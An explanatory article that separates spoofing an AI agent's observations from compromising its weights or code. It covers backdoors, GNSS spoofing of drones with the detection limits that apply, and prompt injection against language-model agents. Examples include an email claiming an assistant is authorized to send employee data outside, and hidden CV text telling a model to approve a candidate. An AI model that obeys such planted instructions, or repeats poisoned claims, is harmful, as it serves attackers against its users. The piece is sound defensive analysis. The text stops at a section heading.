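# Spoofing what an AI agent observes versus compromising the agent itself

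## What is the difference between spoofing an agent and compromising it?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and does it, often without a person approving each step. Examples include a delivery drone that steers by satellite signals and a program that reads a company's email and pays the invoices it finds. A model usually makes the decisions. It is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Ordinary software gathers sensor readings or documents, runs the model on them and carries out the output.

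An attacker can make an AI agent do the wrong thing by spoofing it or by compromising it. Spoofing falsifies what the agent observes but leaves the agent itself intact. Engineers mostly use the word for attacks on sensors, but here it covers any case where an intact agent observes something false. Compromise alters the agent's own weights or code. Either attack could send a drone to the wrong field, so the damage may look the same from outside. But the repairs have little in common, and an organization that has paid for protection against one attack will want to know how well it is protected against the other.

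### Where each attack enters

Researchers write the model's share of the work as a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does:

a = π_θ(o)

Here o is the observation (a sensor reading, web page, retrieved document or tool result), a is the action, and θ denotes the weights. If a model picks actions partly at random, as language models usually do, π_θ gives a probability for each action instead of a single action.

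Spoofing replaces the agent's observation o with a false one, o′. The agent then computes π_θ(o′) as its makers intended and acts on the result. An attacker who compromises the agent can instead replace its weights θ with θ′, so that it computes π_θ′(o) from a correct observation. An attacker can also compromise an agent by changing the software around the model and leaving the weights as they are. For example, a few lines of code could discard the model's output and send a different command to the motors.

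This division fits fairly well with the attacker capabilities that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control of "testing data", meaning the inputs a deployed model receives, allows spoofing. So does "resource control", meaning control over outside material that a model consumes while running, such as the documents a search returns. Control of the model's parameters or source code allows compromise. Control of training data also allows compromise, even though the attacker handles only data, because training turns that data into weights, so θ has already changed by the time the agent runs.

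The distinction between spoofing and compromise mostly matches the one Vassilev and colleagues draw between deployment-time and training-time attacks. The two differ when an intruder overwrites the weights of an agent already in service, which is compromise even though it happens at deployment.

Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, a form of spoofing in which an attacker alters an input slightly so that an intact model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for an x′ within some small distance of the original input x that changes the model's answer, preferably to one the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues list known cases, including stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles that swerved into the opposite lane. The observation itself can be accurate, since a sticker on a stop sign is really there and the camera records it faithfully.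 This still counts as spoofing because the model's weights are the intended ones and the error comes in with the input. Prompt injection, in which a language model obeys text planted in an observation as an instruction, is spoofing for the same reason.

### Two tests

The definitions suggest two questions to ask about an agent that has misbehaved.

1. Would a known-good copy, given the same observations, have acted the same way?
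2. Would the suspect agent act properly on true observations?

A known-good copy is a version of the agent whose weights and code someone has verified are the intended ones. True observations are those the agent would have received if the attacker had not interfered.

A drone has to carry a parcel to a house three kilometers due east of its depot, but it sets the parcel down in a field 500 meters south of the house. Suppose first that someone transmitted a false position signal that placed the drone 500 meters north of where it really was. The reported position was too far north, so the software steered south until that position matched the destination. For the first test, an investigator loads the known-good copy of the software and feeds it the recorded readings. It also steers south, because south is the correct direction given those readings. For the second, the investigator flies the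 suspect drone with a genuine signal, and it reaches the house. The agent was intact, but the position it observed was false.

Now suppose the signal was genuine throughout, but someone had altered the drone's software to shift every destination 500 meters south. The parcel lands in the same field, but both tests give the opposite result from the spoofing case. The known-good copy, given the recorded readings, continues east where the suspect drone turned away, and the suspect drone, flown again on a true signal, returns to the field.

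Two yes-or-no questions allow four results, and the other two turn out to mean something as well.

| Known-good copy acts the same on the same observations? | Suspect agent acts properly on true observations? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Spoofing |
| No | No | Compromise |
| No | Yes | Compromise that shows only on certain inputs |
| Yes | No | A flaw in the intended agent, or both attacks at once |

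The third row describes a backdoor, hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. Backdoors are the reason for having two tests, since an investigator who ran only the second would fly the drone on ordinary signals, see nothing wrong and clear it. A backdoor also involves both kinds of attack, because the attacker has to change the agent and then show it the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. In the fourth row, "known-good" means only that the copy is the one its makers intended, even if they intended a bad agent.

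These tests are harder to apply in practice. If a model acts partly at random, a single disagreement with the copy proves little, so the investigator has to compare how often each action comes up over many runs. Steering also changes what a drone observes next, so the investigator has to make the comparison step by step along the recorded flight. The record must also come from somewhere the attacker could not reach, since altered software can write a false log.

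Whether an attack is spoofing or compromise also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Tampering with a satellite receiver that is a separate box could be classified as either, provided the investigator decides beforehand where the agent's boundary lies and takes the recording there. Here the agent is the model and the software that runs it, so tampering with the receiver is spoofing, while tampering with the code so that it misreads an intact receiver is compromise.

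False sensor data is a well-studied threat to robotic vehicles. In *SoK*, a review of sensor spoofing, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) modeled how these vehicles turn readings into actions and derived 103 possible spoofing attacks from the model. Earlier work had verified 26 of them but had not considered the other 77.

### How official documents divide the risks

Most published schemes draw their lines elsewhere, and that makes their findings harder to use for the question of which defenses carry over. In January 2026 NIST asked industry and researchers for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sorts the risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside an agent into three groups:

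- attacks at training time or while the model is running, in which the model meets hostile data (prompt injection is the example given) or data poisoning compromises it;
- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor;
- uncompromised models that still threaten security, for instance by exploiting loopholes in the goal they received or by pursuing the wrong goal.

The first group includes both spoofing and compromise, since a hostile web page leaves θ unchanged but poisoned training data changes it. Planting a backdoor by poisoning the training data belongs to the first group by method and to the second by result. The third group is the "flaw in the intended agent" from the table, because no attacker is present and a known-good copy would behave just as badly.

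The grouping seems to reflect how the notice was drafted more than a settled position, because four days after it appeared the same institute described the same request differently. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* (CAISI is its Center for AI Standards and Innovation) puts data poisoning under "insecure models" and treats models that encounter hostile data separately, which is very nearly the distinction between compromise and spoofing.

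The second drone does not fit any of the three groups. NIST set aside security flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication, and an intruder who logs in and edits a destination has used that kind of flaw. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. This is reasonable for a document about what is new in machine learning, but it is incomplete for anyone defending a drone, since altered code and altered weights can produce the same flight.

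Respondents also complicated the categories. M3AAWG, an industry working group against online abuse, urged NIST to look beyond attacks on training to the poisoning of an agent's memory while it runs, including the databases it searches and the notes it keeps. Such poisoning leaves the model's weights intact, but the false material persists. In their *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

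A later US document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), groups spoofing with compromise and separates both from the agent's own misbehavior. It uses "super intelligence", the term the federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explained in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. Actions that follow from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as "instructed", so they fall outside this definition. This grouping helps a team decide whom to blame but not what to repair.

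Academic surveys differ just as much in how they classify these attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts both tampered weights and tampered retrieval data in its supply-chain compromise class. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts attacks into eight classes by causal mechanism and puts backdoors and memory poisoning in different ones. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) comes closer to separating spoofing from compromise, with one heading for manipulated observations of the environment and another for compromised components. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) comes closest, classing attacks on training data as permanent because they modify the model itself. NIST's own taxonomy may still change, since NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November, with a new index of attacks on agents, and is taking comments until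 December 18.

### Measuring a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent behaves as the attacker wanted. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives an example involving IT operations agents, which diagnose faults by reading a system's logs and measurements. Pasquini and colleagues planted hostile content in that data and reached an average success rate of 90% against agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while evading three detection tools. Those models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from this result. Any such rate also covers only the attacks that were tried. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most defenses in this field are based on experience rather than proof, so a new technique can defeat them.

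Many defenses are detectors, which give each input or episode a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, often determines whether a detector is usable. At a rate of 1%, a company with 10,000 ordinary flights a day gets 100 false alarms a day, and its staff will soon stop reading them.

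Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. AUROC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-attack, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector works well at a low false positive rate. A detector that ranks 90% of spoofed flights above every normal flight and cannot tell the remaining 10% from normal ones has an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A detector that ranks every spoofed flight above 95% of normal flights but below the top 5% also has an AUROC of 0.95. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the first catches about nine in ten spoofed flights and the second catches none.

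### What it means for a defense to transfer

A defense built and tuned against one kind of attack transfers if it also lowers the success rate of the other kind, without retuning and without more false alarms. The condition on false alarms is needed because a detector that flags every flight would catch both kinds. Transfer comes in degrees. Suppose a check tuned on false position signals cuts the success rate of spoofing from 80% to 10%, but cuts the success rate of attacks through altered software only from 80% to 75%. The check works well against spoofing but barely transfers to attacks through altered software.

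A defense inside the agent can work against spoofing but fail when the agent itself is compromised. Suppose the drone's own software compares the satellite position with an estimate from its motion sensors and turns for home when the two disagree. This check still runs as designed when an attacker fakes the satellite signal, but an attacker who can rewrite the software to change the destination can usually delete the check too. Training a model to be suspicious of odd inputs has the same weakness, because that suspicion is stored in θ and an attacker who can change θ can train it away. A defense inside the agent may still survive a compromise if the attacker does not know about it or does not bother to remove it, but this is not guaranteed.

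Among the controls NIST asked about, model-level controls are inside in this sense, and human approval of consequential actions is outside. The middle category, agent-system controls, includes both kinds. Among them are the wording of the agent's instructions, which an attacker who controls the software can rewrite, and continuous monitoring, which can run on a separate machine.

A safeguard outside the drone can still miss one of the two attacks. A cryptographic check that the weights and code are the intended ones can expose the second drone before takeoff, but it will always pass the first, whose weights and code are unchanged. A separate controller that cuts in whenever the drone strays from its permitted corridor would stop the second drone on the way to the field, because the controller runs its own code and altering the drone's software does not disable it. But if the controller reads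 its position from the same satellite receiver, the false signal that misled the first drone also gives the controller a wrong position. A ground radar or a phone call from the customer still waiting for the parcel would not have that weakness.

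## How are navigation systems fed false positions, and how do they notice?

A satellite receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to reach it. America's GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou all work this way, and engineers call them global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit, the time and a long repeating code. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code in time until it lines up with the incoming one, and takes the shift as the delay. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a delay of 0.07 seconds puts the satellite about 21,000 kilometers away.

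The clock in an ordinary receiver is cheap, and its error throws every distance off by the same amount. Engineers therefore call the measured distance a pseudorange. For satellite i it is

ρ_i = ‖p − s_i‖ + b + e_i

where p is the receiver's position, s_i is the satellite's position, b is the clock error converted to meters, and e_i is noise. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It solves for all four unknowns together, which means that a false signal can corrupt the receiver's clock as well as its position. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, recount an accident at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, when numerous phones within about 10 meters of an improperly terminated signal simulator locked onto its output and reported the wrong date or time.

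### Why a receiver accepts a false signal

The codes on civil signals are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that sends the same codes. By the time the real signals reach the ground, they are fainter than the receiver's own electronic noise, so a nearby transmitter's signal can easily be stronger. In Argo and colleagues' model, a forged signal has the same mathematical form as a genuine one, except that the attacker chooses its power, delay, frequency and phase. With suitable delays, the attacker can make the receiver calculate a false position even though its arithmetic is correct.

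Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns the signals in noise and leaves the receiver with no position. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk, because pilots usually see the effects of jamming at once, while a spoofed position may appear on the display with no warning. The difference matters even more for an agent without a pilot. A drone programmed to land when it loses its position will land if it is jammed, but will fly on if it is spoofed, because it still has a position.

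### The White Sands demonstration

In June 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, to try to take over a drone at White Sands in New Mexico. His team did so repeatedly, controlling a hovering helicopter drone from about a kilometer away, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The false signals made the drone compute an altitude higher than the one intended, and it changed height to correct the error, according to the student newspaper The Daily Texan's *UT professor's UAV hacking brings him before Congress* (2012). This was purely spoofing because nobody had tampered with the drone's software.

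The university called it the first unequivocal demonstration of its kind. Iran had claimed the year before that it brought down an American military drone by spoofing, but nobody had proved it. A person using the navigation system won't necessarily notice the spoofing. Argo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spoofed a phone that was giving directions to a driver, who ended up as much as 1 km from the destination without realizing anything was wrong.

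Humphreys told Congress that July that his team's equipment was out of reach for the average person, or even the average hacker, but that programmable radios and commercial signal simulators were making such equipment easier to obtain. In *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) proposed requiring spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones over 18 pounds in national airspace, and asked the government to fund a cryptographic signature on a civil GPS signal. He also warned that even the best defenses were not foolproof.

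### How often it happens

Spoofing is now routine in some airspace, though the published figures measure different things. In its safety report for 2025, IATA (2026) found that reported GPS spoofing incidents had risen by 193% since 2023, and reported jamming by 67%. These increases depend on both how much interference occurs and how often crews report it.

IATA also collects data recorded automatically by aircraft, which avoids that problem. Aircraft in its data-sharing program lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, but the rate barely rose in 2025, to a provisional 57.1. However, a lost signal suggests jamming more than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

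EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives two figures that seem to contradict each other. The first, from a regional safety report by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, is 10,497 spoofing reports from January 2023 through September 2024. The second is an estimate that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between July 15 and August 15, 2024. EconoTimes credits this estimate to an ICAO workgroup, but the GPS Spoofing WorkGroup was a project of OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators. If the estimate is even roughly right, most spoofed flights never produced a report in ICAO's count.

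Much the same gap appears at sea. UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO) takes reports from merchant ships in and around the Red Sea and the Gulf. Its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) lists 618 ship reports of GNSS interference in the year to August 28, only 24 of them in the last 30 days. It also lists 26,358 anomalies in a single week in AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their own positions, though one ship can produce many anomalies. UKMTO says the two datasets are concentrated in the same areas, which makes it more confident about where the interference is. Neither number separates spoofing from jamming.

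The widely repeated figure of more than 1,100 ships affected within 24 hours at the start of the 2026 conflict with Iran appears to come from Windward, a company that sells maritime tracking. Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz* reports an earlier Windward figure of 970 ships a day in mid-June 2025. Windward described the 2026 episode as jamming, but ships falsely appeared at airports and at a nuclear power plant, which suggests that at least some of it was spoofing.

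Armed forces cause much of this, and IATA calls them the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Some of it is probably defensive. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, suggests that Gulf states may be interfering with signals along their own shores to divert Iranian-built attack drones.

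False positions also appear far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reported that at least seven ships near Los Angeles and Long Beach broadcast positions that jumped on January 29, 2026, and that a US military GPS test was the most likely cause. In September, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had not finished assessing the risks from spoofing and jamming and had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

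### Checking the satellites against each other

One container ship off California appeared to be moving at more than 100 knots. No container ship can go that fast, so a simple speed check in the software would have rejected those positions. Most defenses refine this idea by comparing the reported position with something else that constrains it and raising an alarm if the two disagree.

The easiest way for a receiver to check a satellite's signal is to compare it with signals from other satellites. Four pseudoranges determine the four unknowns exactly, so a receiver that sees ten satellites has six extra measurements. It finds the position and clock error that best fit all ten, then checks the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and predicted pseudoranges. If one satellite's signal is off by 300 meters, no position fits all ten well and the residuals grow. Aircraft receivers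 have long used this method to detect faulty satellites.

An attacker is harder to detect than a fault because the attacker can forge all ten signals to agree on the same false position. The residuals are then as small as they are in normal operation.

Receivers can also examine the signals themselves. The automatic gain control, a circuit that keeps the incoming signal at a usable level, sharply reduces its amplification when a strong transmitter appears. Forged signals sent from one antenna also arrive from a single direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. But measuring direction usually takes several antennas, and Argo and colleagues found that many published methods need raw data that phones don't provide. Gain readings also vary between phone models. Cheap drones may well have similar limits.

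### Comparing with motion sensors

A drone also carries accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure its motion without any outside signal. Its software can add up those measurements from a known starting position to predict the next satellite fix. Comparing the prediction with the actual fix is another residual check, and it works even if an attacker has forged every satellite's signal.

Suppose that the prediction and the fix each have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 meters along some direction, and that the errors are independent. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference is

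√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 m

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations, which is about 21 meters here. The check will catch a false signal that suddenly moves the position fix by 100 meters, or 14 standard deviations. A 10-meter shift would trigger the alarm on only about one reading in eighteen.

The designer can't simply tighten the threshold, because that would cause more false alarms. If the errors follow a bell curve, genuine readings exceed even a threshold of three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, which gives a drone that checks once a second about ten false alarms an hour. Practical systems often wait for several alarms in a row, which cuts false alarms but gives a brief deception more time to work undetected.

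Slow drift is a more serious problem than small jumps. Motion sensors accumulate error, so navigation software normally uses satellite fixes to correct its predicted position. An accepted false fix therefore corrupts the prediction used to check the next one. In a simplified case, the software checks once a second and moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each accepted fix. If the false position drifts away at 1 meter per second, the gap between the prediction and the fix settles at 10 meters, well inside the tolerance. After a little over eight minutes, the drone is 500 meters off course, as far as the parcel drone was when it missed the house, and the check may have raised only a few scattered alarms.

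One remedy is to keep a separate position prediction that takes no satellite corrections. It can't be fooled in this way, but its error grows quickly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 meters per second squared, which is small for a cheap sensor, produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² meters after t seconds, or 18 meters after one minute and 1,800 meters after ten. The tolerance for disagreement between the prediction and the satellite position has to widen at the same rate, and a patient attacker can stay within it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends checking against motion sensors or cameras in real time, but still describes stealthy spoofing as hard to detect.

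### False data that fit the model

Research on power grids gives a general reason why these checks fail against a coordinated attack. Grid operators can't measure everything directly, so they estimate the state of the network from many meter readings and use residuals to throw out bad ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that this check cannot detect some false readings, however large they are.

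Write the measurements as

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H is a known matrix that gives the readings each state should produce, and e is noise. The operator computes the best-fitting state x̂ and checks whether the residual z − Hx̂ is small. Now suppose that the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state. The best fit moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

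(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the residual from before the attack. The false component looks just like a real change in the state, so the check has nothing to find. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

For example, two sensors might measure the same position and read 100 and 102 meters. The best estimate is 101 meters, and each reading is 1 meter from it. Adding 50 meters to both readings moves the estimate to 151 meters, but each reading is still 1 meter from it. Adding 50 meters to only one reading puts both readings 24 meters from the new estimate if the lower one is changed, or 26 meters if the higher one is.

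Satellite positioning has the same structure once the equations are linearized around an approximate position, with the three coordinates and the clock error as x. A similar problem arises in drone swarms that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between drones. An attacker who shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount leaves the distances between those positions unchanged, so they still match the measurements. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and proposes absolute anchors as the defense. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for signs of the attack in the signals themselves, since a transmitter on the ground is close enough that its direction and distance differ noticeably between drones.

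To choose Hc, the attacker has to know H, which is public for satellites but usually isn't for a power grid. The attacker also has to control enough of the measurements. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m measurements and n unknowns, control of any m − n + 1 measurements is always enough. With ten satellites and four unknowns (three position coordinates and a clock error), seven are enough. The three remaining genuine measurements can't determine all four unknowns, so some false solution always agrees with them.

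A defender can use the same algebra to decide which measurements to protect. If the attacker can't alter a set of measurements that is enough to determine the state, any false component of the form Hc must leave that set unchanged, which is possible only if c = 0. For a receiver, the signals from four well-spaced satellites would be such a set if nobody could forge them.

### Signing the signal

Galileo now offers part of this protection through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on July 24, 2025. The satellite attaches a short cryptographic tag to its navigation data and, about half a minute later, releases the key that made the tag. By then it is too late to forge a message with the key, provided the receiver has the approximate time from another source. The receiver checks the tag and confirms that the key comes from Galileo. The service is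 free, and many existing receivers need only new software, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). In outdoor tests in Norway, the agency found that receivers with OSNMA could distinguish genuine navigation messages from altered ones.

All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry a tachograph with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Drones have no such mandate, and the survey of drone security lists limited availability to civilians as a drawback of cryptographic authentication.

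OSNMA authenticates the data a satellite transmits, such as its orbit and clock corrections. The receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time, which OSNMA does not authenticate. An attacker can therefore still produce a false position by altering the timing and leaving the data unchanged. The European GNSS Service Centre says that OSNMA reduces the effect of spoofing but does not prevent it.

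A second service, the Galileo Signal Authentication Service, would protect the timing by encrypting one of the ranging codes so that an attacker can't generate it in advance. The receiver records a piece of the signal, waits for OSNMA to release the relevant key, and uses the key to decrypt a copy of the code it has downloaded. If the copy matches the recording, the receiver has a distance measurement from a signal that only Galileo could have produced. The design allows one such check every 30 seconds, so the vehicle must rely on other sensors in between.

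This service is not yet available. Internal testing began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gave 2026 as the target for encrypting the signal on nearly all the satellites. In July 2026 the Centre still listed the service as a future enhancement, along with authentication for the data that GPS satellites broadcast. Even with encryption, someone could receive the genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay, though a receiver with a good clock of its own could notice the delay.

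### What to steer by after an alarm

A navigation system that detects spoofing still needs another source for its true position. For airliners, IATA advises crews to compare their position with ground radio beacons, inertial navigation and air traffic control, and to fall back on beacons or a controller's directions if the satellite position is wrong. Crews may need these backups for a while, because IATA found in data from about 370,000 flights that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

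A small drone has fewer choices. Suppose the parcel drone detects the false signal 3 kilometers from its depot and turns back at 15 meters per second, steering by motion sensors alone. The return takes 200 seconds, and with the accelerometer error used above, the drone ends up about 200 meters from the depot. To finish the trip, it needs a camera that recognizes landmarks or a radio beacon at the depot. If it has neither, the attacker can no longer choose where the drone goes but can still stop the delivery, which is about what jamming would have achieved.

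With three independent position sources, the software can do more than raise an alarm. It can estimate the position by taking the median, the middle value of the three. Suppose the satellite receiver puts the drone 600 meters east of some point, while the motion sensors put it at 104 and the camera at 98. The false satellite reading pulls the mean far off, to 267, but the median is 104 and would stay there even if the false reading were 6,000. As long as only one source is false, the median always lies within the range of the two good readings.

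If two of the three sources are false and report 600 and 610, the median is 600 and the correct source looks like the faulty one. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014) that no formula can accurately recover the true state when more than half the sensors are under attack. Recovery also fails when exactly half are under attack. If two sensors report 100 and two report 600, the readings are the same whether the true value is 100 or 600.

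Fewer than half the sensors must therefore be false, but that isn't always enough, because each sensor may measure only part of the state. A satellite gives one distance, and a receiver needs four to work out its position and clock error. If there is no noise and the satellites are well spread across the sky, a receiver that sees ten can detect that something is wrong when up to six signals are false, but it can work out its true position only when up to three are.

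These counts also assume that the sensors fail separately. One transmitter can imitate both GPS and Galileo, and the two receivers would then outvote the camera. A motion-sensor estimate that takes its corrections from GPS isn't fully independent either. The defender should count how many separate things an attacker has to falsify, which may be far fewer than the number of sensors.

### The computer that does the comparing

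All of these checks run inside the agent, so they work only while its software is intact. Adding sensors doesn't help against altered code, because the same program processes all their readings. Three computers could each compare the readings and vote, but the designer would then have to get agreement among computers that may be corrupted, which is a different problem from averaging sensor readings.

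Even a check that the attacker leaves alone can miss a compromise. The drone whose software moved every destination 500 meters south had a genuine satellite signal and working motion sensors. Its predicted position and its satellite fix would have agreed to within a few meters all the way to the field, since both were correct. A navigation check tests only whether the reported position is true, so it can't detect a wrong destination. Anomaly checks on neural networks also look for departures from normal, but they can examine the model's internal activity as well as its inputs, so this example doesn't show how well they would detect altered weights.

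## What happens when a language-model agent reads false documents or tool results?

A language-model agent relies on text to decide what to do, much as a drone relies on radio signals to navigate. An agent that pays a company's invoices, for example, reads emails, looks up suppliers on the web and receives results from other software, called tools. Anyone who can write part of that text can spoof the agent.

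Hostile text can give an agent false information or new instructions. Suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier falsely says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. An agent that believes it will pay a thief while still doing the job its owner gave it. In the second kind of attack, called prompt injection, the email might instead tell any AI assistant reading it to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. An agent that obeys is working for the attacker, even if all its information is correct.

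Both attacks are spoofing, but a defense against planted instructions may do nothing about false claims.

### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(x_{t+1} | x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence x_1 to x_t contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the supplier's email and the agent's own earlier output. The formula has no separate place for text that the model should read but not follow.

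Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can type a piece of a command and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The usual fix is to send the command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as a value, so the text can't change what the command does.

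A prompt has no separate place for data that the model will never treat as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a model that scores CVs for a recruiter. One CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Because the model only predicts the next token, he thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

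*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST's request for advice on agents, traces the problem to the basic design of digital computers, which keep code and data in the same memory. Each new kind of computing platform has brought its own version of the problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues think agents may be the most severe case, because ordinary text now functions as code.

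Developers label the parts of a prompt with tags that mark, for example, where the user's turn begins. But the tags are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how models use these tags. It used probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whose words the model takes a passage to be. The probes were trained on identical web text wrapped in each of five tags, so they could learn only the effect of the tags and not of writing style. When the tag and the style conflicted, the model followed the style. It internally represented planted text that imitated a more trusted role as coming from that role, and gave the text that role's authority.

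*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representation, with no enforced separation. The proof has three parts:

- the shared representation does not reliably preserve where a piece of text came from;
- untrusted text enters the same computation that determines the model's behavior;
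- a finite amount of training can't cover the infinitely many ways to word one instruction.

The theorem rules out a perfect defense but sets no minimum rate of successful attacks. It also depends on the lack of enforced separation, and some researchers are trying to add that separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, to take system instructions and user input as separate parallel streams. On nearly every prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded less often than against the same models trained on a single stream, even though the training included no attacks. It is unknown whether this would work as well in large models. OpenAI, which sells agents that browse the web, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved,'" as Fortune (2025) reported.

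### Why a filter for instructions misses a lie

Many companies filter the agent's inputs for planted instructions. The email about the supplier's new bank account would pass the filter because it contains only a factual claim. A genuine notice could be identical except for the account number. The residual check on a power grid has the same problem, since it can't catch false readings that look just like a real change in the network.

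Even attacks that do contain instructions are becoming harder to filter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks for the reader, it claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. Its instruction relied on the false claim of authorization, and OpenAI says that filters usually miss such attacks because spotting them is as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

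*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even if engineers managed to separate instructions from data completely, false data could still do harm, for instance through the values an agent passes to its tools. The invoice agent would obey only its owner but still pass the thief's account number to the payment software.

Plain falsehoods already mislead commercial AI products. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that did not exist. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated the claim, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Businesses have a motive to do the same. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites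 a study which found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of the time it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

Fake online shops are a costlier example. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and found risky sites, such as fake versions of real retailers, in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the answers that included such a site recommended it, and only 9% warned against it.

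### Poisoned retrieval

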